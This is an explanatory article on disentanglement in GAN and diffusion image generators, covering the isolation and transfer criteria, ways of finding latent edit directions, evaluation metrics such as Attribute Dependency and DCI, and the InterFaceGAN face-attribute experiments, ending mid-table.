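# Disentanglement in image generative models: the two criteria and how they are tested

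## The two criteria and the models they apply to

An image generative model is a neural network trained on a large collection of pictures to produce new ones. Disentanglement is the ability to change one attribute of a picture, such as a smile, the age of a face, or snow on a roof, without changing the rest. An attribute, also called a concept, is any property of an image that people can name. Photo editing depends on disentanglement, which also interests researchers who study what neural networks have learned.

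Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, name two properties that a well-disentangled model should have. It should be able to modify one aspect of an image without changing the others, and the parameters that produce the modification on one image should transfer to similar images. In their example, adding "with smile" to the prompt "a photo of person" should change the person's expression but not their identity. The setting that adds the smile should then work on people of other genders and races.

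The isolation criterion requires that an edit leave unrelated features unchanged. Entanglement is a failure to meet this criterion, in which an edit to one attribute also changes another. The transfer criterion requires that an edit learned on some images also work on similar ones. It covers only similar images because an edit that changes a person's smile, for example, isn't expected to work on a photograph of a church.

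A model can pass either criterion and fail the other. If every face has its own adjustment that adds a smile and changes nothing else, but the adjustment found for Anna's face gives Boris a beard, isolation holds and transfer fails. If a single adjustment puts eyeglasses on any face and also makes it look twenty years older, transfer holds because the effect is the same on every face, but the edit is entangled, so isolation fails. *GANravel* (2023), which presents a tool for repairing edits by hand, shows a similar case in practice, where a glasses edit also ages the face and alters the mouth.

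### From random numbers to a picture

The two criteria apply to two families of model. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the first, the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the latent code z, into an image G(z). The discriminator outputs the probability that an image came from the training set. Training pushes the discriminator's output towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones, while pushing the generator to raise the discriminator's output on G(z) (Goodfellow, *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, 2017). If both networks had enough capacity, then at equilibrium the generator's images would follow the same distribution as the training data, and the discriminator would output ½ for every image.

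After training, the generator works alone. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (Shen, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a deterministic function from a latent space to the space of images. A latent space is a space of internal numbers that a model starts from or passes through when it makes an image. In a GAN, each point in this space is one code, commonly a few hundred numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the same code always gives the same image. The code is a plain GAN generator's only input, so every difference between generated faces, such as pose, lighting or glasses, must come from it. Changing the code is therefore an obvious place to start when editing a face.

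Diffusion models build a picture gradually. Generation starts from an array of pure random noise, $X_T$, and a network removes some of the noise at each of T denoising steps until a clean image, $X_0$, remains. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, each step computes

$$X_{t-1} = a_t X_t + b_t\,\epsilon(X_t, t, c_t)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the trained denoising network. Its inputs are the current noisy image, the step number t and a text embedding $c_t$, a list of numbers that a text encoder computes from the prompt. The coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed in advance for each step. Some diffusion samplers add fresh noise at every step, but Wu and colleagues set that noise to zero, so the finished image depends only on the starting noise and the text embeddings: $X_0 = g(X_T, c_{1:T})$. The embedding is usually the same at every step, but the equation allows a different one at each step.

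This has the form of the GAN's function with an extra argument, but a diffusion model has several candidates for "the latent space". The starting noise $X_T$ is the formal counterpart of z, but it is laid out like a picture. Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model that Wu and colleagues study, denoises a compressed version of the image with four channels and an eighth of the final height and width. For a 512 × 512 picture, the noise is therefore 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers, each belonging to a particular patch. The text embedding is another candidate, and in a run of 50 denoising steps it can be changed at each one. The denoising network's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to an output, are a third candidate, and the network recomputes them at every step.

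Researchers have looked for disentanglement in several of these places. In their review of earlier work, Wu and colleagues describe one method that shifts the activations in a middle layer of the U-Net (the usual denoising network, which shrinks its input and then expands it again) and another that trains an additional encoder to summarize the image and feeds that summary to the diffusion model. Their own method edits the text embeddings. Failing to find disentanglement in one of these places therefore doesn't rule it out in the others, and an edit that works at late denoising steps may have a quite different effect at early ones.

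### Directions and how to find them

Most attempts at disentangled editing look for a direction: a vector which, added to a model's internal numbers, changes one attribute. For a GAN, Shen and colleagues write the edit as

$$z_{edit} = z + \alpha n$$

where n is a direction of unit length and α is the edit strength, that is, how far the code moves along n. If a positive α makes a face smile more, a negative α should make it smile less. A global direction is a single n for every image. A local direction is one computed for a particular image, or for one neighbourhood of the latent space, and it may be useless elsewhere. The natural test of transfer is to take a direction found on some images and add it to the codes of held-out images, meaning images that played no part in finding it.

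The strength of an edit has to transfer too. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* (2021) reports that users of text-guided editors built on StyleGAN, a family of high-resolution GANs, often tune the strength by trial and error for each image, and that the value is hard to calibrate across images. Such a direction only partly meets the transfer criterion, because it makes the right kind of change to a new face but users can't tell in advance how far to move along it.

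There are three usual ways to find a direction. One is to subtract the average codes of two labelled groups. *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018) does this for a GAN combined with an encoder that maps each face to 1,024 numbers. Its "smile vector" is the average code of 1,000 faces labelled as smiling minus the average code of 1,000 faces labelled as not smiling. Adding the vector to a face's code produces a smile, and subtracting it produces a frown. Shen and colleagues instead use labels to train a linear classifier that separates codes with the attribute from codes without it, and take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary as their direction. Both methods can pick up unwanted attributes. The difference between two averages contains every attribute on which the groups differ, so if the people with glasses are also older,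 as Shen and colleagues note they tend to be, the glasses vector will also change apparent age somewhat. A classifier can likewise use age as a clue to whether someone wears glasses.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. It cannot find useful directions in a GAN's initial random codes, z, because they are drawn from a standard normal distribution, which varies equally in every direction. *GANSpace* (Härkönen et al., 2020) therefore applies PCA further inside the network. In StyleGAN, it uses W, an intermediate latent space that the network computes from z. In BigGAN, which has no such space, it runs many random codes through to an early layer, applies PCA to the activations there, and uses linear regression to find the matching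 directions in z. A person then looks at how each component changes an image and names the components that have a recognizable effect.

PCA does not guarantee that a direction of large variance corresponds to a single attribute. In *GANSpace*, one of the leading components for StyleGAN2 faces rotates the head but also changes gender expression and identity. Applying it only to the first few layers of the generator leaves a relatively pure rotation. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) retested the method in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* and concluded that its edits are varied and of high quality but can be highly entangled. They got better separation from independent component analysis, which is designed to find statistically independent components, whereas PCA components are only uncorrelated.

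The remaining way is to optimise against a text description using CLIP, a model that places images and sentences in a common space so that one can compute how well a picture matches a phrase. *StyleCLIP* (Patashnik et al., 2021) uses CLIP to edit StyleGAN images by three methods. The first adjusts the code of a single image until CLIP scores it as closer to the phrase. The second trains a small network for each phrase to output a suitable step for any image. For many phrases, these steps turned out to be similar whatever the starting face, as one would expect if a global direction existed. The third method computes such a direction directly. Users can request any edit they can describe in a sentence. But the edit is optimised to raise CLIP's score, so if CLIP associates a phrase with more than the user meant, the edit can include those extra changes.

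Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, care about both criteria because each counts against a way that an edit could succeed without the model representing the concept separately. With enough numbers to adjust, an optimiser can often find a change that puts a smile on one particular face, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to smiling. Such a change is unlikely to work on other faces, so successful transfer makes that explanation less likely. A direction that works on every face may still represent a bundle of concepts, such as "older person with glasses", and isolation is evidence against this. A direction that passes both tests is better evidence that the model represents the concept separately. It is not conclusive, because the tests show only that the image changes when someone pushes the model along the direction, and the model might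 still rely on something else when it produces a smile unaided.

### Where the criteria come from

The vocabulary of disentanglement predates GANs. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) argued that data arise from many underlying factors, and that a good representation should disentangle them. An image, for instance, results from interactions among light sources, object shapes and surface materials, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object that is not there. Their account contains both criteria in outline. They argued that the representation should separate the factors, and assumed that what a system learns about one factor mostly holds across many settings of the others.

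Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, also credit Bengio and colleagues with an early and much-cited definition, in which a change in a single latent dimension corresponds to a change in a single factor and leaves the others alone. Several later papers adopted it. Other researchers reverse the definition. Kumar and colleagues, in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017), hold that a change in a single factor should change very little of the representation. The first version, which is the isolation criterion applied to a single coordinate instead of a direction, is the relevant one for image editing because an editor changes the latent values and looks at the resulting image.

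Higgins and colleagues, in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), came close to disentanglement on simple two-dimensional images. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them, and made the training favour simple, independent codes more strongly. Of the ten latent units, five represented the factors behind the images, such as position, scale and rotation, and the other five carried no information. Higgins and colleagues called the result good but not perfect.

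In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that images alone cannot guarantee disentanglement. For any latent distribution with two or more independent coordinates, there are infinitely many ways to mix the coordinates so that each new one depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays exactly the same. For example, a two-dimensional standard normal distribution is a round cloud that looks the same after a 45-degree turn, but if the old axes were smile and age, each new axis is a mixture of both. A method trained only on images cannot tell which set of axes is the right one unless it has built-in assumptions that happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and mainly found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than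 the choice of method, and that they could not identify the good models without labels.

According to the paper, the proof does not rule out disentanglement in practice. But it removes any reason to expect attributes to line up with the coordinates of a GAN's latent code, which is initially drawn from the same kind of rotationally symmetric distribution. It is therefore sensible to search for directions at any angle, using labels, a text description or human judgment to choose among them.

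Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, did arithmetic on the latent codes of an early GAN trained on faces. They took the code for a man with glasses, subtracted the code for a man without glasses and added the code for a woman without glasses. The generator turned the result into an image of a woman with glasses. Codes from single images gave unstable results, so they averaged the codes of three examples of each kind. The same arithmetic on raw pixels produced only a noisy overlap of faces. They also built a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and looking right, and adding it to the codes of random faces changed their pose.

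The turn vector is an early case of transfer, since it worked on faces that were not used to make it. The evidence for isolation is weaker. The arithmetic shows that gender and glasses can vary separately in the code, but a picture counts as a success if it shows any woman with glasses, and nobody checked that she was the same woman as before. Radford and colleagues also showed both results only in pictures and did not report how often the arithmetic worked.

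Researchers now also train models to meet the criteria. *DISSECT* (2021) observes that most measures of disentanglement check that different latent dimensions produce distinct changes and that each dimension produces similar changes. These two properties are close to isolation and transfer, and *DISSECT* trains a generator to satisfy both. *Bridging the gap to real-world language-grounded visual concept learning* (2025) swaps some concept representations between images during training and uses an objective that favours outputs in which only the swapped attributes change.

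The two criteria leave open what counts as an unrelated feature. Almudévar and Ortega point out that real factors are seldom independent: a banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow, and a strawberry is very unlikely to be. A latent variable that tracks shape will carry information about colour, however well the model separates the two. They therefore require that the shape variable give no further information about colour once the shape is known. Face editing raises the same difficulty. If an age edit turns the hair grey, one observer will call that entanglement and another will call it part of ageing. Any isolation score depends on which features the evaluator decided should stay the same.

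## How the two criteria are measured

To test either criterion, an evaluator has to turn "the smile changed" and "nothing else changed" into numbers. Let $s_j(x)$ be a score for how strongly attribute j appears in image x, such as the output of a network trained to detect smiles. Different attributes have different scales, so each change is divided by $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of that score over a large set of generated images. Moving a code z along a direction n with edit strength α then changes attribute j by

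$$\Delta_j(z,\alpha)=\frac{s_j(G(z+\alpha n))-s_j(G(z))}{\sigma_j}$$

The same formula works for a diffusion model if the starting noise stays the same and the direction acts on either a text embedding or internal activations.

For isolation, let t be the target attribute and U the list of attributes that ought to stay the same. The evaluator fixes a target change δ, say one standard deviation, and finds for each image the strength $\alpha_z$ that produces it. The criterion holds if

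$$\Delta_t(z,\alpha_z)=\delta\quad\text{and}\quad|\Delta_j(z,\alpha_z)|\approx 0\ \text{ for every } j \text{ in } U$$

For transfer, the evaluator finds the direction and a single strength α* on one set of images and applies both, unaltered, to a held-out set H. The criterion holds if

$$\operatorname{mean}_{z\in H}\,\Delta_t(z,\alpha^*)\approx\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\operatorname{SD}_{z\in H}\,\Delta_t(z,\alpha^*)\approx 0$$

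where SD is the standard deviation across the held-out images.

An isolation test adjusts the edit strength for each image, because otherwise a weak edit would appear better isolated than a strong one. A transfer test must keep the strength fixed, since retuning it for each held-out face would hide any difference in how strongly the direction acts from face to face.

### A worked example with four faces

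Anna, Boris, Carla and Dina are four invented faces with scores for smile, age and glasses. A researcher uses the first three to find two directions, P and Q, that are supposed to add a smile, and holds out Dina for testing. The table gives the change in each score, in standard deviations, at edit strength 1.

| Face | P: smile | P: age | P: glasses | Q: smile | Q: age | Q: glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
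| Anna | +0.50 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +1.00 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Boris | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.10 | +1.00 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Carla | +0.50 | +0.10 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Dina (held out) | +0.45 | +0.15 | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.50 |

On Anna, Boris and Carla, the average absolute change in age and glasses at strength 1 is 0.10 for P and 0.15 for Q, but P adds only half as much smile. If every effect grows in proportion to the strength, P at strength 2 adds one standard deviation of smile, the same as Q at strength 1, and P's average side effect doubles to 0.20. Q therefore has better isolation when both add the same amount of smile.

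The researcher applies both directions to Dina at the strengths that worked on the others. P raises her smile score by 0.90, close to the intended 1.00. Q raises it by only 0.40 and lowers her glasses score by half a standard deviation. Raising Q's strength to 2.5 would produce the full smile, but it would also lower the glasses score by 1.25 standard deviations, and her glasses might well disappear. So P transfers better, although Q isolates the smile better on the faces used to find it.

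An edit that does nothing scores better on isolation than both of these edits. Its side effects are exactly zero on every face, and so is the spread of its effect on held-out faces. Only the target change, which is 0 instead of 1, shows that the edit failed. *Alterbute* (Reiss, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a diffusion-based editor that changes the colour, texture, material or shape of an object. In one experiment, a version of the network that received its reference picture differently failed to make the requested edits and returned the source image largely unchanged. That version would have scored very well on a measure of preservation alone.

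### Attribute classifiers and Attribute Dependency

Nobody knows the true amount of smile or age in a realistic picture, so most evaluations use attribute classifiers, networks trained on labelled photographs to detect one attribute each. A classifier's raw output, the logit, can be any number, and a final step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, used classifiers to define Attribute Dependency (AD), which measures how much an edit to one attribute disturbs the others. For a target t and k other attributes, it comes in two versions:

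$$\text{mean-AD}=E\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right],\qquad \text{max-AD}=E\left[\max_{i\neq t}\frac{|\Delta l_i|}{\sigma(l_i)}\right]$$

Here $\Delta l_i$ is the change in the logit for attribute i, and E is the average over images. The published formulas leave out the absolute-value signs, but according to the text, the aim is to measure the magnitude of each change. Without the signs, Dina's small gain in age would cancel part of her loss of glasses.

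Mean-AD can hide a large side effect. If an edit moves one non-target attribute by 1.5 standard deviations and leaves the other 29 unchanged, mean-AD is only 0.05. Max-AD would be 1.5, but it is the largest of many noisy measurements, so it is above zero even for a perfect edit.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman use bisection to match edit strength. They start from images with little of the target attribute and choose a desired change in its logit, between 0.25 and 1 standard deviation. They then narrow the range of possible strengths until the actual change is within 0.05 standard deviations of the desired one. They avoid very strong edits, which produce unrealistic images on which classifiers behave unpredictably. The paper also includes a control with no edit, in which only the generator's fine noise inputs vary, slightly altering the texture of hair, skin and background. The classifiers'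 outputs still change a little, so a difference between two editing methods is meaningful only if it is larger than the variation in this control.

The procedure drops any image for which the search fails within 20 attempts, and compares all methods on the same 3,000 images for which it succeeded. This makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the faces on which some method could not produce the attribute, and those failures matter for transfer. *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore also reports a success rate, which is the share of images that reach the target change before they stop looking realistic. For black hair, editing a single channel of StyleGAN2 gave a cleaner edit than a direction taken from a linear classifier, with a mean-AD of 0.16 against 0.23, but it succeeded on 58% of images, against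 93% for the classifier's direction.

Wang and colleagues add region purity, a measure that does not depend on a list of attributes. It is the share of the total squared pixel change that falls inside the target region, such as the eyebrows. The classifier-based direction for bushy eyebrows succeeded on 96% of images, but 95% of the pixel change lay outside the eyebrows (a region purity of 0.05). Region purity can detect background changes that any attribute classifier would miss, but not unwanted changes inside the target region, such as lipstick that appears along with a smile. It also makes little sense for attributes like age that affect the whole face.

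Relying on classifiers raises two main objections. Classifiers cover only the attributes that someone labelled, so a face's earrings can change to a different pair without changing any score. They may also have learned the same correlations as the image model. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman report that their lipstick classifier typically detects lipstick on a woman but may miss it on a man who is plainly wearing it, and that their grey-hair classifier may miss grey hair on women.

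They respond by ignoring the classification and using only the change in the classifier's logit, which they found follows the visible change more closely. They prefer logits to probabilities because light and strong lipstick can both get a probability near 1. Using the change corrects for a logit that is off by a constant amount for men, but not for errors caused by the edit itself. If a direction makes a face more feminine, the lipstick logit may change although no lipstick has appeared, and the evaluator will record a side effect that isn't there. The reverse error is more worrying for isolation. A "lipstick" direction that mostly feminises the face could reach its target score with little lipstick, and the evaluator could detect this only with a separate gender score.

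### The DCI scores

AD tests one edit at a time. The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018, instead test a whole latent space without editing anything. For each attribute, the evaluator trains a model to predict it from the latent code and records how much each latent coordinate contributes to the prediction. These contributions form a matrix M, with a row for each coordinate and a column for each attribute. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), a paper on interpretability methods, gives the definitions as

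$$P_{ij}=\frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}},\qquad D_i=1-H_K(P_i),\qquad C_j=1-H(\tilde P_{\cdot j})$$

where $\tilde P_{\cdot j}$ is column j scaled to sum to 1. H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of shares is spread, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. Disentanglement, $D_i$, is 1 if coordinate i helps to predict only one attribute and 0 if it helps to predict all of them equally. Completeness, $C_j$, is 1 if a single coordinate carries all the information about attribute j. Informativeness is higher the more accurately the model predicts the attributes.

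Of the three DCI scores, D is closest to the isolation criterion, but it measures individual coordinates, whereas an editor can move in any direction. If the attributes do not line up with the axes, D will be low, although a diagonal direction might still change only the smile. Completeness matters even less for editing, since a direction can combine a hundred coordinates as easily as one. A low DCI score therefore doesn't show that good directions are missing. A high score does show that single coordinates are likely to make good controls, which is why Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman use DCI to compare StyleGAN2's latent spaces.

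Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke raise a more basic objection in *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*. They conclude that four of the five standard metrics they examined, including DCI, fail two requirements: a metric should give a high score to every representation that has the property it is meant to measure, and a low score to every one that lacks it.

Their first counterexample against DCI has 11 attributes and 11 coordinates. Each coordinate gives 80% of its importance to its own attribute and 2% to each of the other ten. They regard this representation as disentangled, since every coordinate mainly reflects one attribute and is about equally insensitive to the rest. Its DCI score is only 0.6. One could defend the low score because a fifth of the importance goes to the wrong attributes, but the entropy formula also makes the score depend on how that fifth is distributed. If each coordinate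 gave the whole fifth to a single wrong attribute, the score would rise to 0.79. DCI therefore gives a higher score to a smile coordinate that visibly ages the face than to one that spreads the same misplaced importance over ten attributes, where nobody might notice it.

The other counterexample has two attributes and two coordinates. One coordinate predicts its attribute perfectly, and the other is nearly useless, with importances of 0.09 and 0.01. The overall disentanglement score is still 0.957, because it weights each coordinate by its total importance and the useless one hardly counts. This is a good reason not to quote the disentanglement score alone, but it is less damaging to DCI as a set of three scores, because the second attribute is barely captured and informativeness should be poor.

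Only the mutual information gap (MIG) met both requirements. For each attribute, it takes the information carried by the most informative coordinate, subtracts the information carried by the second most informative, and divides by the attribute's entropy. But Sepliarskaia and colleagues assess MIG against a different property, that a change in one attribute should alter only one coordinate. They point out that a coordinate can satisfy this property even if it captures several attributes. MIG may therefore be a sound metric, but it does not measure isolation.

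Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, extended the original DCI framework with scores for the representation's explicitness, or how easily a predictor can read the attributes from it, and its size. These additions are useful because two spaces may contain the same information while one needs a far more powerful predictor to extract it. DCI-ES still does not test edits. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, requires a metric to give the minimum score to a completely random or fully entangled representation. Measures of side effects need a similar reference score for an edit that does nothing.

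### Distances between whole images

Some measures compare the pictures before and after an edit without naming any attributes. Perceptual distance passes both images through a trained vision network h and compares the internal features instead of the pixels. Wu and colleagues, who named the two criteria in 2022, use the version

$$\mathcal{L}_{perc}=\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert_1$$

where x is the original, x′ is the edited image and the bars mean the sum of absolute differences. Perceptual distance can register changes that no one thought to label, but it counts the requested change along with the unwanted ones. Covering a street in snow should produce a large distance and adding an earring a small one, even if both edits are perfect. The distance is therefore useful only for comparing edits that achieve the same target change. The comparison can also run the other way, as in a test on diffusion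 transformers that gives every method the same budget of perceptual change, measured by DreamSim.

Identity similarity measures how well an edited image preserves the person or object in the original. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman use FaceNet, a face-recognition network, to convert each face into a list of numbers, then measure the distance between the lists. The software crops the face first, so this distance doesn't reflect changes to the background. For objects, researchers often use DINO, a general-purpose vision network, or CLIP's image encoder, and report the cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

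CLIP can also compare a picture with a phrase. The usual score, CLIP-T, is the cosine similarity between the edited image and the target text, such as "material: wood". It measures only the target change, so a newly invented wooden chair may score higher than a faithful edit of the original chair. Directional CLIP similarity instead compares the change from the old image to the new one with the change from the old prompt to the new one. An unchanged image gets no credit because there is no change to compare. But the usual form measures only the angle between the two changes, not their size, and any unwanted associations in CLIP affect the score. A straight line between two prompts may also poorly represent attributes that follow curved paths in CLIP's space.

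In their 2022 method, Wu and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the directional CLIP loss and the perceptual loss. Both terms are needed because leaving the image unchanged would minimise the perceptual loss, while changing the person could still give a low CLIP loss if the smile were right. The sum is a sensible training objective, but a method that has optimised these two losses will look better on them than on other measures, so a fair test needs different measures.

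In *Alterbute*, Reiss and colleagues argue against using the usual scores, DINO and CLIP image similarity, to judge changes to an object's own attributes. They argue that an editor that returns the original object can score highly on both, while a correct change of material can lower both scores even if people still recognise the object. In their results, a rival editor, UltraEdit, scored best on both measures, with 0.841 for DINO and 0.922 for CLIP against Alterbute's 0.815 and 0.914. Yet people preferred Alterbute's result in 80% of direct comparisons with UltraEdit. Reiss and colleagues have an interest in discounting measures on which their method does not come first, but their objection does not depend on their results, because an unedited picture always has perfect similarity to itself.

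### Human judges

Those preferences came from a forced-choice study in which 166 participants saw pairs of edited images in random order and chose one from each pair, considering both whether the change matched the prompt and whether the object still looked like the original. Each comparison with a general-purpose editor covered 100 edits, each rated five times. People can notice a swapped earring or a subtly different face that no classifier was trained to detect, and they won't normally prefer an edit that changes nothing.

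Because one answer covers both questions, a preference of 80% doesn't show whether the rival failed to change the material or changed the object's identity as well. Asking the two questions separately would help. The preference is also relative, so both edits may be bad. Reiss and colleagues put the same question to three vision-language models, which read both images and text. The models preferred Alterbute to UltraEdit in 79% to 86% of cases. This agreement suggests that such models can stand in for people in a large study, but their answers are ambiguous in the same way because they also answered the combined question.

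The system in *Omni-Attribute* (Chen, Siarohin and colleagues, 2025) extracts one named attribute from a reference picture, such as a person's identity, and uses it in a new picture. Ten people and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave separate ratings for how faithfully the attribute carried over, how well the result matched the text, and how natural it looked. Separate scores can expose a trade-off that a single score would hide. One training setting widened the similarity gap between shared and differing attributes from 0.61 to 0.74, which looks like better separation, but the fidelity of the wanted attribute fell from 0.64 to 0.51.

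### Score trends across many starting images

None of these measures tests transfer when applied to a single image. Jeong, Liu and Berger (2022), in *Interactively Assessing Disentanglement in GANs*, apply the same direction to many starting codes and examine how the scores change. For each code, they first remove the part that lies along the direction, so that every face starts from a neutral position, and then take evenly spaced steps on both sides of that position. They plot each classifier's score against the step and fit a straight line. The slope gives the size of the effect, and R² gives the share of the variation in the score that the line explains.

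A direction that transfers well should have similar slopes for the target attribute across all starting faces. Jeong and colleagues show a "youth" direction in StyleGAN that transfers poorly. On one face it changed little besides apparent age, on a second it also changed the smile, and on a third it removed the eyeglasses. An average over the three would show a successful age edit with moderate side effects, but not that the side effects differ from face to face.

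Similar slopes do not establish isolation, because side effects can be just as consistent. The slope of a straight-line fit also may not distinguish an attribute that appears suddenly halfway along the path from one that grows steadily. R² is a poor measure of whether an attribute stays the same, since it can be high for a tiny but steady drift and low for a flat score with random noise. The test must also use held-out starting faces.

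### Which attributes count as unrelated

Which attributes belong on the list U is partly a matter of judgement. Jeong and colleagues expect smile and cheekbone scores to rise together, because a smile lifts the cheeks, and they ask the user to decide whether a correlation is sensible. Hairstyle is a harder case. When Chen and colleagues transfer Vincent van Gogh's identity to new scenes, most of the pictures also keep his hairstyle. They count this as leakage and suggest training on more examples of hairstyles, but they call it an open question whether hairstyle is inherently part of identity. If it is, a perfect identity edit should carry it over, and a metric should not penalise the edit for doing so.

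Objects pose the same problem. Reiss and colleagues point out that if identity means only "car", almost any edit preserves it, but if it means one particular car with its exact paint and shape, changing either attribute changes the identity. They define identity at a level in between, such as "Porsche 911 Carrera", because people name objects that way. They also note that some attributes physically constrain each other. For example, an object whose material becomes gold cannot stay black.

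The choice of unrelated attributes can change which direction scores better. In the example with four faces, someone might argue that a smile deepens the lines around the eyes, so a slightly higher age score is part of smiling and age should be left off the list. With glasses as the only unrelated attribute, the average side effect at matched strength on Anna, Boris and Carla is 0.10 for both P and Q, so Q loses its advantage in isolation. Evaluators can limit the problem by fixing the list before they run the test and publishing the change in each attribute separately, so that readers who would choose a different list can redo the calculation.

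## Face attributes in an early GAN: the InterFaceGAN experiments

Shen and colleagues named their framework InterFaceGAN, short for "interpreting face GANs". Their main experiments, in 2019, used PGGAN, a 2018 GAN that turns a code of 512 numbers into a 1024 × 1024-pixel image of a face. PGGAN was trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs, without attribute labels. It has no intermediate latent space like StyleGAN's W, so the directions in these experiments lie in the space of the initial random codes, z.

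### From 500,000 faces to five directions

The classifiers that supply the directions need labelled codes, but random codes have no labels. Shen and colleagues therefore trained an attribute predictor, using the image-recognition network ResNet-50 and the labelled photographs of CelebA. It predicts smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, along with the positions of five facial landmarks, which they used to compute whether the head turns left or right. They treated all five attributes, including head direction, as binary, with "turned right", "laughing", "old", "male" and "wearing glasses" as the positive classes.

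They then generated 500,000 faces from random codes and scored each one with the predictor. They needed so many partly because PGGAN very rarely generates a face with glasses. For each attribute, they kept the codes of the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and left out the middle, where the predictor is less reliable. A middle-aged face, for instance, is hard to label as young or old.

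InterFaceGAN trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the flat boundary with the widest margin between two groups, on a random 70% of these 20,000 codes, each labelled high or low. The direction for the attribute is the unit vector n perpendicular to this boundary, known as its normal vector.

Shen and colleagues used the remaining 30%, or 6,000 codes per attribute, as a validation set. They also tested each boundary on 480,000 random faces, including the ambiguous ones. The table gives the percentage of faces on the correct side of the boundary, according to the predictor.

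| Test set | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 high-confidence faces | 100.0 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| 480,000 random faces | 90.3 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 84.2 | 80.1 |

The first row shows that a flat boundary separates clear cases almost perfectly. But clear cases make up only 4% of the faces, and on random faces the boundary for age is wrong about a quarter of the time. Some of these errors must come from the predictor, since many faces have no obvious correct answer. The rest would occur because the true boundary isn't flat, but we can't work out from the accuracy alone how many errors have each cause.

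To estimate the size of the gap roughly, suppose that a face's age score and its position along n follow a joint normal distribution, and that the predictor classifies half of the faces as old. Then 75.3% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, so position along n accounts for about half of the variance in the age score. For pose, the same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.95, or nine-tenths of the variance.

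The 80.1% accuracy for eyeglasses is harder to interpret. If fewer than 19.9% of the faces wear glasses, a rule that always answered "no glasses" would do better. The problem may be the position of the boundary rather than the direction. The SVM learned from equal numbers of faces with high and low scores, so its boundary may be misplaced for a population in which glasses are rare. Editing uses only the direction, so a misplaced boundary would not affect it.

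### What a step along one direction does to another attribute

Shen and colleagues assume that each attribute score is proportional to the code's signed distance from the attribute's boundary:

$$s_j(z)=\lambda_j\,n_j^{T}z$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is a positive number that sets how quickly the score for attribute j changes with distance. Suppose an editor moves the code by α along the direction for another attribute, i. Subtracting the old score from the new one gives

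$$s_j(z+\alpha n_i)-s_j(z)=\alpha\,\lambda_j\,n_j^{T}n_i$$

In this model, the effect of an edit does not depend on the starting code, so it is the same for every face, and transfer is perfect by assumption. The side effect depends on the dot product $n_j^{T}n_i$, which for unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. If the two directions are at right angles, the dot product is zero, and a step along one leaves the other score unchanged.

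The units become simpler once the scores are standardised. Because z is standard normal and $n_j$ has unit length, $n_j^{T}z$ has a standard deviation of 1, so the score has a standard deviation of $\lambda_j$. Dividing by it gives the standardised change used earlier to define the isolation criterion:

$$\Delta_j=\alpha\,n_j^{T}n_i$$

A step of length 1 therefore moves the target attribute by one standard deviation and every other attribute by its cosine with the target.

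The model also predicts how attributes vary together in random faces. The covariance of two scores is $\lambda_i\lambda_j\,n_i^{T}n_j$, and dividing it by the scores' standard deviations gives their correlation, $n_i^{T}n_j$. So the cosine between two directions should equal the correlation between the two scores across generated faces. Shen and colleagues measured both, using all 500,000 faces for the correlations.

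| Pair of attributes | Cosine between directions | Correlation in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Smile and gender | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Pose and age | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Pose and gender | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Smile and eyeglasses | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Pose and smile | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Pose and eyeglasses | −0.04 | 0.00 |
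| Smile and age | 0.04 | 0.02 |

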